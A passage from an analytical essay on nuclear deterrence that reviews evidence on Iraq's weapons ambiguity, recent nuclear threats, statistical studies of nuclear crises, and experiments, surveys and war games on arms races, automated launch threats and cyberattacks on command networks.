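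Prime ministers' public statements can still affect the guess. In 2016 Theresa May told Parliament that she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 people. Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the opposition, had said that he would never use nuclear weapons. An enemy would presumably have put s lower under a Corbyn government, whatever he wrote in his letters.

### Iraq and the weapons that did not exist

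American officials hardly believed in Perimeter, although it was real. They made the opposite mistake about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. Iraq destroyed its stocks in 1991, but did much of it in secret and later had little proof to show inspectors. The inspectors left in 1998, and by the time they returned in November 2002, American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iraq had these weapons. The United States invaded in March 2003.

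The usual explanation is that Iraq was practising deterrence by doubt, the policy that Baliga and Sjöström modelled. The historians Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray found support for this in captured documents and interviews with Iraqi prisoners. Saddam Hussein told senior colleagues that Iraq had no such weapons, but he rejected a suggestion that he remove all doubt, because that might encourage Israel to attack. After his capture he told an FBI interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the American reaction to his refusal to admit inspectors.

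The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer thinks this makes the policy sound more deliberate than it was. In her account, the regime faced a cheater's dilemma. Admitting everything might have helped Iraq end the sanctions, but each admission exposed earlier lies and gave the inspectors reason to suspect more. Officials also hid things from each other and from Saddam, and some kept obstructing inspectors when he wanted them to cooperate.

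Both accounts can be partly true, since a leader may welcome a doubt he did not plan. Saddam's statements are weak evidence for a consistent policy, because he told different audiences different things, and as a prisoner he had reasons to present his mistakes as strategy. In both accounts, the doubt wasn't mainly for the Americans. Saddam expected France and Russia to restrain the United States, and thought an American attack would probably stop short of taking Baghdad.

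Doubt about whether Iraq was armed did not deter the United States, because the suspected weapons were a reason to attack as well as a reason not to. Suppose that Iran would gain 30 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 100 by attacking an armed one. Iran holds back if it thinks the chance that Iraq is armed is above 23 percent. Suppose also that the United States would lose 20 by invading an unarmed Iraq, 30 by invading an armed one, and 60 by leaving an armed one alone. It invades if it thinks the chance that Iraq is armed is above 40 percent. To deter both, Iraq would have to keep both enemies' estimates between 23 and 40 percent, but American officials were close to certain that it was armed.

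The difference between 20 and 30 is small because chemical weapons would do limited harm to troops with protective suits, and Iraq could not hit American cities. Secret nuclear missiles that could reach Washington would have made the figure much larger.

By the end Iraq could not remove the doubt about its chemical weapons when it tried. Woods and his colleagues describe a 2002 message that told Iraqi units to check that they had no chemical agents left. American analysts, who had seen years of deception, took it as evidence that Iraq was hiding some. The case shows how doubt can persist after it stops being useful. It is a poor guide to whether doubt would protect a state that did have a few hidden nuclear weapons, because an attacker would risk a much greater loss.

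### Threats that did not prevent attacks

In June 2025 Ukrainian agents hid small attack drones in cargo trucks near air bases across Russia, some as far away as the Amur region on the Chinese border, and launched them using Russia's mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, they destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all, including some used for nuclear command. Russia had stated in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. It responded with conventional weapons, firing 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, according to Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

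Ukraine evidently believed that Russia wouldn't carry out the threat. Perkovich (2026) offers a method for making such judgements in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*. He divides words into allusions, which only remind people of nuclear weapons, and expressed threats. He divides actions into gestures, which the other side is meant to notice, and real preparations. He asks four questions about words and five about actions, and the more often the answer is yes, the graver the danger. I answer them below for three episodes, but only roughly, because much of the evidence is secret.

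| Question | Russia, September–October 2022 | French submarines, March 2022 | Russia after the June 2025 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the leader who can order a launch make the statement? | Yes | No statement | Yes, in 2024 |
| Was there a clear demand? | Roughly | No | Roughly |
| Did the losses meet the state's own criteria for nuclear use? | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Was immediate action needed to relieve the danger? | Possibly | No | No |
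| Was the action secret? | Yes | Unannounced | None reported |
| Was it very hard to detect? | Apparently | No | None reported |
| Was it rare? | Apparently | Yes | None reported |
| Did it involve nuclear weapons? | Possibly | Yes | None reported |
| Did it look more like preparing an attack than protecting forces? | Unknown | No | None reported |

In September 2022, as Russian troops were retreating, President Putin promised to use all available weapons to defend Russian territory, adding "This is not a bluff". American intelligence intercepted military communications and told President Biden that there was up to a 50 percent chance of Russian nuclear use if the front collapsed and Russia's control of Crimea was in doubt. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich judges that the September 2022 threat was the only serious one.

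The French case shows why the answers need weighing as well as counting. President Macron sent two extra missile submarines out, putting three of France's four at sea together for the first time. He didn't announce it but intended Russia to notice. Three of the five answers about actions are yes, yet Perkovich reasonably treats the deployment as a gesture, because France had made no demand and submarines at sea are safer from attack.

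A state that really means to use a nuclear weapon will probably hide its preparations so that the enemy can't strike them first, but a state that wants to deter has to let the enemy see something. The most serious threats may therefore be the hardest to see, and only governments with very good intelligence can apply Perkovich's method properly. He has seen no details of the evidence from 2022. He also sets aside how the targets reacted, so his method can help show whether a threat was serious but not whether it worked.

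A warning may not even arrive in time. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1986–87, a leader of Pakistan's nuclear programme told an Indian journalist that Pakistan would use the bomb if its existence was in danger. The journalist spent several weeks seeking a higher bid for the interview, so the warning came out much later than intended.

Perkovich's approach also changes how to interpret the Soviet nuclear threats against China in 1969, which Wu Riqiang used as evidence that a tiny Chinese arsenal didn't deter. The Soviet Union raised the alert level of its missile forces in the Far East for several days. In September a Soviet writer with KGB connections warned in a London newspaper that the world would learn of a strike only afterwards, but added that there were "no noticeable preparations for war" in Moscow. The historian Michael Gerson, whom Perkovich cites, found no evidence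 that Soviet leaders ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. If they never did, the episode shows that China's weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union from making threats, but not whether they would have stopped an attack.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 was their most serious conflict since 1999. India blamed Pakistan for a massacre of tourists in Kashmir and struck targets across the border, and each side then attacked the other's air bases. Both had well over a hundred nuclear warheads. President Trump said afterwards that he had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". But the Indian and Pakistani analysts whose work Perkovich draws on concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought that the other had. Pakistan's army reportedly announced a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons, but the defence minister then denied that it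 had met. Judged by Perkovich's questions, the reported announcement was at most an allusion to nuclear weapons.

The Kritik Bakış essay takes these attacks, and Iran's missile strikes on Israel, as evidence that "nuclear deterrence is not working". Nuclear weapons did not prevent the attacks, but none of the attackers tried to destroy or disarm a nuclear-armed state. A Russian threat to start a nuclear war over ten bombers was never very believable, because the war would have harmed Russia more than losing the bombers did. The essay also acknowledges that Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory and that NATO has increased its aid to Ukraine only gradually. Both are what one would expect if each side fears nuclear war.

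The more worrying possibility is that small conventional attacks could wear down a second-strike force without any one of them justifying a nuclear reply. If each raid destroys 15 percent of the remaining bombers, five raids leave only 44 percent of them. Russia could withstand those losses because it has hundreds of warheads on submarines and missiles. A state that kept its whole deterrent at a few known bases could not, and it might use its nuclear weapons before the fifth raid.

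Nobody can tell from these cases whether such attacks are becoming more common because nuclear threats are weaker or because drones are cheaper. An attack that Ukraine, Pakistan or India planned but dropped for fear of a nuclear response would be missing from any list of cases. To estimate how often the threat works, researchers need a set of disputes chosen without regard to how they ended.

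## Statistics of nuclear crises

Researchers have mostly relied on two databases that select disputes without regard to how they ended. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data set covers crises of every kind and records whether each state achieved its goals. Todd Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats data set covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force if it didn't get one. A compellent threat aims to make an opponent do something, whereas a deterrent threat aims to stop it from acting. Kroenig concluded from the ICB data that a larger nuclear arsenal helps a state get its way, while Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded from the threat data that nuclear weapons don't help at all.

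### Counting crises and counting threats

Kroenig (2013) argued that the state with more warheads expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so it will run more risk than its opponent. In Powell's formula for maximum risk, this corresponds to a smaller loss from war. According to *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser 2024), Kroenig's sample had 52 dyads (pairs of opponents, each pair entered once from each side) from only 20 crises, all between nuclear-armed states. In this sample, the side with more warheads was more likely to win.

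*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence". They can destroy a disputed city but not seize it. The challenger's survival is also rarely at stake, so the target doubts that the challenger would accept the backlash from using them. The chapter *Standoffs* in their 2017 book gives these results.

| | Nuclear challengers | Non-nuclear challengers |
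|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Predicted success, other factors held constant | 29% | 41% |
| Predicted success against non-nuclear targets | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The figures show no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They don't show that the weapons make threats less effective either, because the 12-point gap in the second row is not statistically significant. The last row is relevant to Kroenig's mechanism, because states that felt safer running risks should have made noticeably more shows of force.

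The two sides define success differently. In the threat data, a threat succeeds only if the target meets every demand and the challenger uses no force. In the ICB data, a state wins if it achieves its goals by any means, including war. Many studies therefore treat the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count it as a failed threat, since Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the United States had to fight. They also object that about 85 percent of the crisis observations in the ICB data contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The ICB data record an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither had threatened the other. Kroenig replied on the blog Duck of Minerva that the data set was well-worn and widely accepted. That is true,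 but it doesn't show that cases like the Congo were nuclear crises.

Their comparisons differ too. Kroenig compared better-armed nuclear states with worse-armed ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Suppose that in crises between nuclear states, the side with more warheads wins 50 percent of the time and the other side wins 20 percent, while non-nuclear states win 35 percent of their crises. Then the better-armed nuclear states win more often than the worse-armed ones, but nuclear states as a group win no more often than non-nuclear states.

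### A handful of cases

The tables in *Standoffs* list 51 threats by nuclear-armed challengers, though a footnote gives the number of challengers as 49. Ten of the threats succeeded, in seven episodes. A demand that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo appears three times, because France, Britain and the United States made it together.

Only seven of the 51 threats targeted a state with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union threatened Britain in 1956, and China twice in 1969 and once in 1979. The United States threatened the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1970, and India threatened Pakistan in 2001. Three of the seven (43 percent) worked. A true success rate anywhere from about 10 to 80 percent is consistent with this result, and reclassifying one outcome would change the 43 percent figure by 14 points.

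The verdicts are also disputed. In *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), Downes and Glaser looked for cases in which a state demanded a change and also threatened to use nuclear weapons, in words or by signals such as alerts. They found ten such threats since 1945, three of them successful. Only 12 percent of the threats by nuclear states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, and 17 percent of Kroenig's cases, met this standard. Downes and Glaser disagree with Sechser and Fuhrmann about some of the most important crises.

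| Crisis | *Standoffs* | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Soviet threats to Britain and France succeeded | Threats failed, since both very likely withdrew for other reasons |
| Cuba, 1962 | American threat succeeded | Threat succeeded, but the Soviet Union also gained something |
| Soviet–Chinese border, 1969 | Both Soviet demands failed | One nuclear threat failed and a later one succeeded |

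China agreed to talks in 1969 only after some minor fighting, so the demand counts as a failure under Sechser and Fuhrmann's strict rule. If the verdicts on this case and on Britain in 1956 were both reversed, the score would still be three out of seven, but the three crises would not all be the same. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley also questioned the choice of "challenger", citing the Cuban crisis, in which the United States made its demand only after the Soviet Union had secretly sent the missiles.

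Both data sets stop early. Sechser and Fuhrmann's ends in 2001, and an article in South Asian Voices notes that Kroenig's leaves out the more frequent clashes between India and Pakistan since then.

Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* that each nuclear crisis depends on particular people and accidents, so treating crises as interchangeable data points hides what decided them. From the records of four crises, they conclude that the leaders responsible found superiority irrelevant at best. Their objection to pooling crises is a good reason to distrust a coefficient estimated from 20 of them. But if crises can't be compared, evidence from four can't show that superiority never matters.

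### How large a lead, and of what kind

Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin reanalysed the ICB data up to 2010. Earlier studies had counted a state as superior if it had even one more warhead than its opponent. Fanlo and Sukin tried every possible threshold, dropping the crises in which neither side's lead was large enough. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023) reports that the one-warhead definition gives Kroenig's result, but the advantage disappears once a state needs at least twice as many weapons to count as superior. When one side had at least 18 times as many weapons, the weaker side deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time. When one side had at least 50 times as many, the stronger side always failed, with one arguable exception.

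These last figures must come from few crises. Nine cases out of 11 would give 82 percent, and judging two of them differently would cut that to 64 percent. The finding that a large lead doesn't reliably help is more robust. It held under six ways of coding the outcomes, and when Fanlo and Sukin defined superiority as three times as many weapons plus a secure second strike. The estimates for late 2026 put the American stockpile at about six times China's, and India's at only about 1.1 times Pakistan's.

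Most of these studies measure superiority by counting warheads, a practice Wohlstetter criticised in 1958. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) objects that statistical studies assume that warheads are the right measure and that states know the true balance. Such data count Soviet missile submarines in full even when American crews were secretly following them, and Soviet leaders had confidence in those submarines. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) uses a more relevant variable, the incentive to strike first. In its model, a stronger incentive greatly lowers the probability of conventional war, as the stability–instability paradox predicts.

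In *Threading the Needle*, Tyler Bowen of the US Naval War College identified 13 demands between nuclear-armed states that relied at least partly on the threat of a limited conventional victory, and judged that five worked. In all five, the challenger could win militarily without crossing dangerous thresholds, and its second-strike capability was strong enough to make it irrational for the target to use nuclear weapons to escape defeat. Every demand that lacked one of these conditions failed.

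Nuclear superiority can't explain why India got more from Pakistan in 1999 than in 2001–02, because Kroenig codes India as superior both times. In 1999 India retook mountain posts near Kargil without crossing the line that divides Kashmir, and Pakistan withdrew. In 2001–02 India mobilised over 500,000 troops to make Pakistan stop supporting militants, but it had no way to win quickly without a large invasion, and Pakistan conceded little.

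Bowen does find that nuclear superiority mattered in Berlin. In 1961 the Soviet Union could have overrun the Western garrison but had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles, so American threats to escalate were believable and Khrushchev dropped his ultimatum. On this account, superiority helps a state that is losing conventionally to resist, but only if that superiority threatens the opponent's second strike. Bowen's evidence is qualitative, and he already knew how the crisis had ended when he judged whether each option was "effective". The result also depends on how outcomes are coded. Bowen counts Berlin as a Soviet failure, while the ICB data count it as a Soviet victory because the Berlin Wall divided the city.

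### The crises that never happen

When a deterrent threat succeeds, there is usually no crisis to count. States also choose which crises to enter, and the states that stay in a crisis are unlikely to be typical. These distortions, called selection effects, can reverse a result.

| | Nuclear state | Non-nuclear state |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent gives way before any crisis | 50 | 10 |
| Disputes that become crises | 50 | 90 |
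| Crises won | 10 | 27 |
| Success rate in crises | 20% | 30% |
| Disputes in which it gets its way | 60 | 37 |

The opponents who cared least gave way before a crisis began, so the nuclear state faced only determined opponents in the crises that occurred. A researcher who saw only those crises would conclude that nuclear weapons were a handicap.

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) explain their result in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* by arguing that a state with a tiny arsenal will concede to a much stronger one before a crisis starts, unless conceding would also threaten its existence. If a crisis happens anyway, the weaker side's survival is probably at stake. Downes and Glaser similarly expect the arsenals to be a poor predictor of who wins, because both sides took them into account before entering the crisis. The exception is a nuclear threat that the target didn't foresee, as with Japan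 in 1945.

Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for selection effects in several ways. Among nuclear states' demands, 51 percent concerned territory or who governs, compared with 72 percent for non-nuclear states, which suggests that nuclear states were not picking harder disputes. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state makes a threat and whether the threat works gave the same result. These checks help, but they don't measure how determined the targets were. A reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable also pointed out that the choice to build nuclear weapons is selective, since ambitious states and states in danger are more likely to make it.

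Downes and Glaser doubt that nuclear states win many concessions without making a demand. They argue that a target would concede in advance only over something large, which historians would have noticed. It could also usually do better by waiting to see whether the threat came. This argument is persuasive for compellence, but it doesn't apply to deterred attacks.

### Nuclear weapons and war

One way around the problem is to study all pairs of states, including those that never had a crisis. An earlier study of this kind implied that pairs in which both states had nuclear weapons were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced this figure to a computing error. Using methods they considered better, they found that nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight.

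A statistically insignificant result doesn't mean that nuclear weapons have no effect on war. Suppose that pairs of nuclear-armed states have accumulated 1,000 pair-years (a pair-year is one pair for one year), and that similar pairs without nuclear weapons fight three wars on average in that time. The nuclear pairs have fought one war, if Kargil counts. If the weapons made no difference, the chance of one war or none would still be about 20 percent. So this record couldn't establish an effect even if nuclear weapons had prevented two wars out of three.

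Bell and Miller also found that when only one state in a pair has the bomb, the pair has more low-level conflict but no more war. They think states expand their interests after getting the bomb, rather than using it as a shield for attacking stronger neighbours. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) disputes their results because they pool all pairs of states, however different. After allowing for those differences, it found that the emboldening effect was less robust and a deterrent effect appeared. This approach seems better in principle, since Bolivia and Nepal, for example, are at peace for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, add that earlier studies overlooked indirect conflict, which they find significantly more likely between nuclear-armed states. Nuclear weapons may therefore affect how rivals fight more than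 whether they fight.

### Why there has been no nuclear attack since 1945

Fear of retaliation is only one possible reason that no nuclear crisis has led to nuclear war. Others are the norm against nuclear use, luck, and the possibility that the leading nuclear powers were satisfied with what they had and saw little to gain from a major war.

The best evidence that something besides fear of retaliation restrains nuclear states comes from their conflicts with opponents who couldn't retaliate. *Standoffs* lists 51 threats, 44 of them against targets without nuclear weapons, and 37 of those 44 failed. The challengers often went to war afterwards, but none used a nuclear weapon. Some targets had nuclear-armed friends, but Panama in 1989 and Afghanistan in 2001 did not. The United States also didn't use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which ended in 1949.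 A norm against nuclear use could explain this restraint, but so could the weapons' limited usefulness. They would have been little help in finding Osama bin Laden, for example. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need records of leaders rejecting a nuclear option that their advisers thought would work.

Under the satisfied-powers explanation, nuclear states with serious grievances should behave more recklessly. Khrushchev was dissatisfied enough to issue two ultimatums over Berlin, but fear restrained him. In August 1961 he told his allies that war was possible and that the Americans "can unleash it", and he then settled for building the Berlin Wall. India and Pakistan are the most useful pair to watch because they keep fighting over a bitter territorial dispute, so satisfaction can't be the reason if they never use nuclear weapons.

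Luck is the hardest explanation to test for the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945. If the chance of an attack had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one would be about 44 percent. At 5 percent a year it would be under 2 percent, so the record is good evidence against a risk that high. But the record is only about twice as likely at 0.01 percent a year as at 1 percent, so it is weak evidence for choosing between those two. Near misses are more informative. During the Cuban crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a test tape made a radar station in New Jersey report a Soviet missile. *Threading the Needle* suggests that American leaders saw a risk of escalation but probably not from these sources. A full list of such incidents, with the number of safeguards still standing in each, would help show whether luck or good design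 prevented disaster, but governments keep most of that information secret.

The Cold War peace between the United States and the Soviet Union fits all of these explanations. The most informative cases would be those in which an angry state faced a rival whose nuclear force it thought it could destroy. There may have been only two, the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and the United States and the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Nobody attacked in either case, but two cases are too few to distinguish between the four explanations.

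## Experiments, war games and simulated crises

Real nuclear crises are rare, but researchers can simulate hundreds of them and change one feature at a time to see its effect. The simulations can't reproduce the danger of a real crisis, because players risk a few dollars or nothing.

### Games played for money

Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, paired players who built up earnings over many rounds. In any round, a player could "deactivate" the other, who then lost everything earned so far, earned much less from then on and could not strike back. A strike brought the attacker no money, so its main use was to remove the danger of being struck. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, report that fear led as many as 80 percent of the players to strike.

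Abbink and de Haan compared four versions of the game to separate spite from the fear of spite. They found no pure spite but a strong fear of it, and trust between the players made them considerably less hostile. In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic similarly found that people will sometimes pay to attack another player in supposed self-defence when doing nothing would earn them more. Schelling had been unable to produce a spiral of fear between two rational players. Real people produced one easily, either because they weren't rational in his sense or because they doubted that the other player was.

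Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race. They paired 228 students for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 and could buy a rocket for AU$1. A strike cost another AU$1.50 and worked only if the attacker had more rockets than the victim, who then lost all past earnings and 90 percent of future ones. If both had the same number, a strike ruined both players, as under mutual assured destruction.

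Ellsberg's critical risk applies to this game. Suppose a player earns AU$2.50 a round and is halfway through. Being struck would cost the player AU$28.50, made up of the AU$15 earned so far and AU$13.50 of the AU$15 still to come. A player with more rockets can remove that danger by striking, which costs AU$1.50, so striking makes sense if the chance of being struck later is above about 5 percent. A player with the same number of rockets would lose AU$28.50 by striking, so striking is not worthwhile however likely a later strike is.

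| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| Visible rockets, one player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| The same, with trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

When the rockets were visible, no player attacked an opponent who had the same number of rockets. In 12 pairs, both players bought a rocket every round and stayed level to the end. In the other 17, one player got ahead, and in 13 of those that player attacked, usually at once.

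When the rockets were hidden, arsenals became unequal in 16 pairs, but no player with the larger arsenal struck. The only three strikes hit opponents with equal arsenals and ruined both players, and one of the players who struck later called it a mistake. A player who can't see the other arsenal must allow for the chance that it is at least as large. If that chance is 40 percent, striking makes sense only when the chance of being struck is above about 45 percent. This is good evidence that doubt can deter people who would strike if they could see the other arsenal. It suggests that better sensors would be dangerous when they reveal a weak opponent, though the 12 pairs who matched each other in full view came to no harm.

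Players spent about the same overall whether their rockets were hidden or visible, probably because even a hidden rocket gives some protection against an attacker who has fewer. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, by contrast, refusing inspections reduces arming. Among the pairs who stayed at peace, those with hidden rockets did spend less (AU$7.96 against AU$10.38).

The half-rocket head start is the closest thing in these games to a technological lead. Of the 21 strikes in that version, 17 came from the player who had started ahead, nine of them in the first round. The other four came from players who had started behind and overtaken the leader. Most of the strikes (15 of 21) came when the gap was only half a rocket. In seven of the nine peaceful pairs, the gap was at least one and a half. A leader that far ahead can wait, because the follower needs at least two rounds to overtake. This fits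 the argument that a weak state is in most danger when its stronger rival can see it is about to catch up. The game probably overstates how much a small lead matters, since half a rocket was enough for complete victory and a small lead in real weapons is not.

With trade, the two players bargained each round over AU$7, and nearly 90 percent of the time they split it equally. Each then received AU$3.50, more than any lottery paid, and a strike would have ended that income. In Ellsberg's terms, trade raised v11, the value of peace, and strikes became much rarer even though one player still had the head start.

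*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested the commitment problem from Fearon's model. In the game, a rising side makes an offer in each of two stages, and a declining side accepts or fights. Between the stages, the chance of winning shifts towards the rising side. The declining side fought less often when the shift was smaller and when the rising side could commit itself, as Fearon's argument predicts. Nonbinding talk between the players and repeated play also reduced these wars.

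At worst, a student in the rocket game went home without most of the AU$31.50 that players earned on average. The games' rules also made retaliation automatic whenever arsenals were equal, so no victim had to decide whether to hit back. The results are therefore evidence of how people respond to s when they know or guess it, but almost no evidence of whether a leader would retaliate after a threat had failed to deter an attack.

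### Threats handed to a machine

It would be hard to simulate the choice between holding back and retaliating when retaliation would mean losing one's own country. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) instead asked British people how much they would believe a dangerous nuclear threat and whether they would give in to it. The surveys covered 800 citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024.

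The citizens and MPs first read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there, with no mention of a nuclear response. They then read a version in which President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had used those weapons. Either Putin would decide whether to launch, or Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both cases, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Each citizen read one of these two threats, and each MP read both in random order.

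Making the threat explicit had a large effect in the first survey. The share of citizens who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 percent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite an American survey experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, who found that the public punishes leaders for backing down from explicit nuclear threats but not from vague ones. This is some evidence that leaders can tie their hands with words, which Slantchev had doubted.

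Automation added to the effect. In the first survey, when a machine rather than Putin would decide, citizens put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12 points higher, and 20 percent instead of 11 percent strongly opposed crossing the line. The wording probably contributed, because one sentence stressed that a computer rather than Putin would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the two later surveys, since a real system might include an override. In their summary of the research, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they report that automation made citizens over 13 points more likely to believe the threat and MPs nine points more likely to back down.

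However, the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, and that nobody can reason with a computer as they can with a person. Many people dislike not knowing the odds, and MPs may too, although a leader who weighs outcomes by their probability should find a chance that is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent as bad as one that is definitely 20 percent. Among citizens in the first survey, belief accounted for only somewhat more than a quarter of automation's effect on their willingness to back down.

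The evidence from MPs is limited. The nine-point difference represents only about ten of the 117 MPs, and since each of them read both versions, some may have guessed that they were supposed to react differently. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of this problem in other surveys. They needed the MPs because citizens may not respond as leaders would on this subject. A review of 162 paired experiments found that elites and the public responded in the same direction over 98 percent of the time, but studies of nuclear issues have found larger gaps between the two groups.

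In a real crisis, the target would also have to judge whether the automated launch system existed. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that no state is likely to let an enemy inspect its launch software, and that a state could falsely claim to have automated its launches to get the deterrent benefit without the danger. If an automated threat adds 13 percentage points to the perceived chance of a launch when the target is certain the system is real, it adds only about 4 when the target thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it is.

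The Estonian scenario concerns a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of a conquest. A threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own cities is already easier to believe, so automation might add less to it. Even if the full 13 points carried over, the chance that the victim's leaders would fire in the earlier example would rise from 5 to 18 percent. That would raise s from 4.5 to about 16 percent, still short of the 21 percent needed to deter a frightened attacker.

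Citizens also thought that an automated system was more likely to launch by accident, while MPs did not. A target that believes this has more reason to back down, but also more reason to fear an attack that nobody ordered, which raises q. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the best protection is a stronger second-strike force, which makes a state less vulnerable to such threats and gives it less reason to automate its own launches. But Britain already has missile submarines at sea, and the threat still influenced some respondents.

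### Attacking the rival's command network

Leaders in a crisis have advisers who argue, and the war game in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) comes closer to this than a survey that people answer alone in a few minutes. The 580 players worked in 115 teams of four to six, each acting as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. They ranged from students to military officers and officials, and more than half were senior professionals. They played for about three hours at places such as the US Naval War College, Sandia National Laboratories and universities.

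In the first crisis, a rival of equal strength stirs up an uprising in a disputed region and claims the region. In the second, the rival invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Some teams had a cyberweapon that would probably cut the rival off from its nuclear forces for an unknown length of time. Some learned that the rival had the same kind of weapon against them. Others had both the weapon and the vulnerability, and the rest had neither.

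| | Weapon, no weakness | Weapon and weakness | No weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crisis: put nuclear forces on alert | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| Second crisis: planned to attack the rival's command network | 82% | 92% | just over 30% |
| Second crisis: used nuclear weapons | 21% | 11% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Nine did in the second, all from the half of the teams that had the cyberweapon. If the weapon had made no difference, the chance of this would be about one in 500.

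The decision model may explain why. If the weapon has an 85 percent chance of blocking retaliation, the chance of retaliation, s, is 15 percent. With the payoffs used earlier, that is enough to deter a calm leader but not one who sees a 20 percent chance of being struck first. In the second crisis, teams learned that the rival was considering a first strike. But the weapon only blocked launches for an unknown time, so the rival might have retaliated later. Most teams that used the weapon seem to have given little thought to this possibility.

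Schneider and colleagues think overconfidence was the main problem. They had described both sides' cyberweapons in nearly identical terms, with the same doubts about each, but players tended to trust their own and play down the rival's. The last column of the table also suggests overconfidence. Almost a third of the teams without a cyberweapon included one in their plans anyway, and many made it the centre of the plan. In the second crisis, 43 teams planned to attack the rival's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on the cyberattack. Some combined it with air strikes or special forces, so a technological lead in one area can tempt a state into a much wider attack.

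The teams with only the weakness behaved more cautiously than many theorists expected. None of them fired early, though a common fear is that a state will do so if it thinks it may lose the ability to fire at all. In surveys after the first crisis, about 60 percent of the players on these teams said the weakness had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so after the second. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work, a doubt that may apply to a first strike as well as to retaliation.

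But some teams with the weakness tried to make retaliation certain by giving up control over it. Schneider and colleagues quote these plans but don't count them, so the article doesn't show how common they were. One team delegated authority to lower-level commanders, ordered them to retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and planned to tell the rival. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site, including the submarines, could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Both plans are versions of Perimeter, except that the players intended to make them public. They also give some support to Horowitz's claim that states automate when they doubt their second strike, though he thought the evidence for it was thin.

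Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberweapon unrealistically powerful, reasoning that if players ignored it, they would surely ignore a weaker one. The players did not ignore it, so the game can't show what effect a realistic one would have. No one played the rival, so teams never faced a response to their plans, and a team that attacked the rival's network never found out whether the attack had worked.

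It is hard to say whether the lack of real danger made the players more reckless than leaders would be. Expertise made no obvious difference. Six of the 48 teams that included a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons in the second crisis, compared with three of the other 49. Many players took the decision seriously, and one reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". If real leaders were one-twentieth as likely to use nuclear weapons as these teams, the 21 percent in the table would become about 1 percent per crisis, which is still far too high. The direction of the effect seems more likely than its size to hold outside the game, because neither kind of team faced real consequences.

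### Crises between language models

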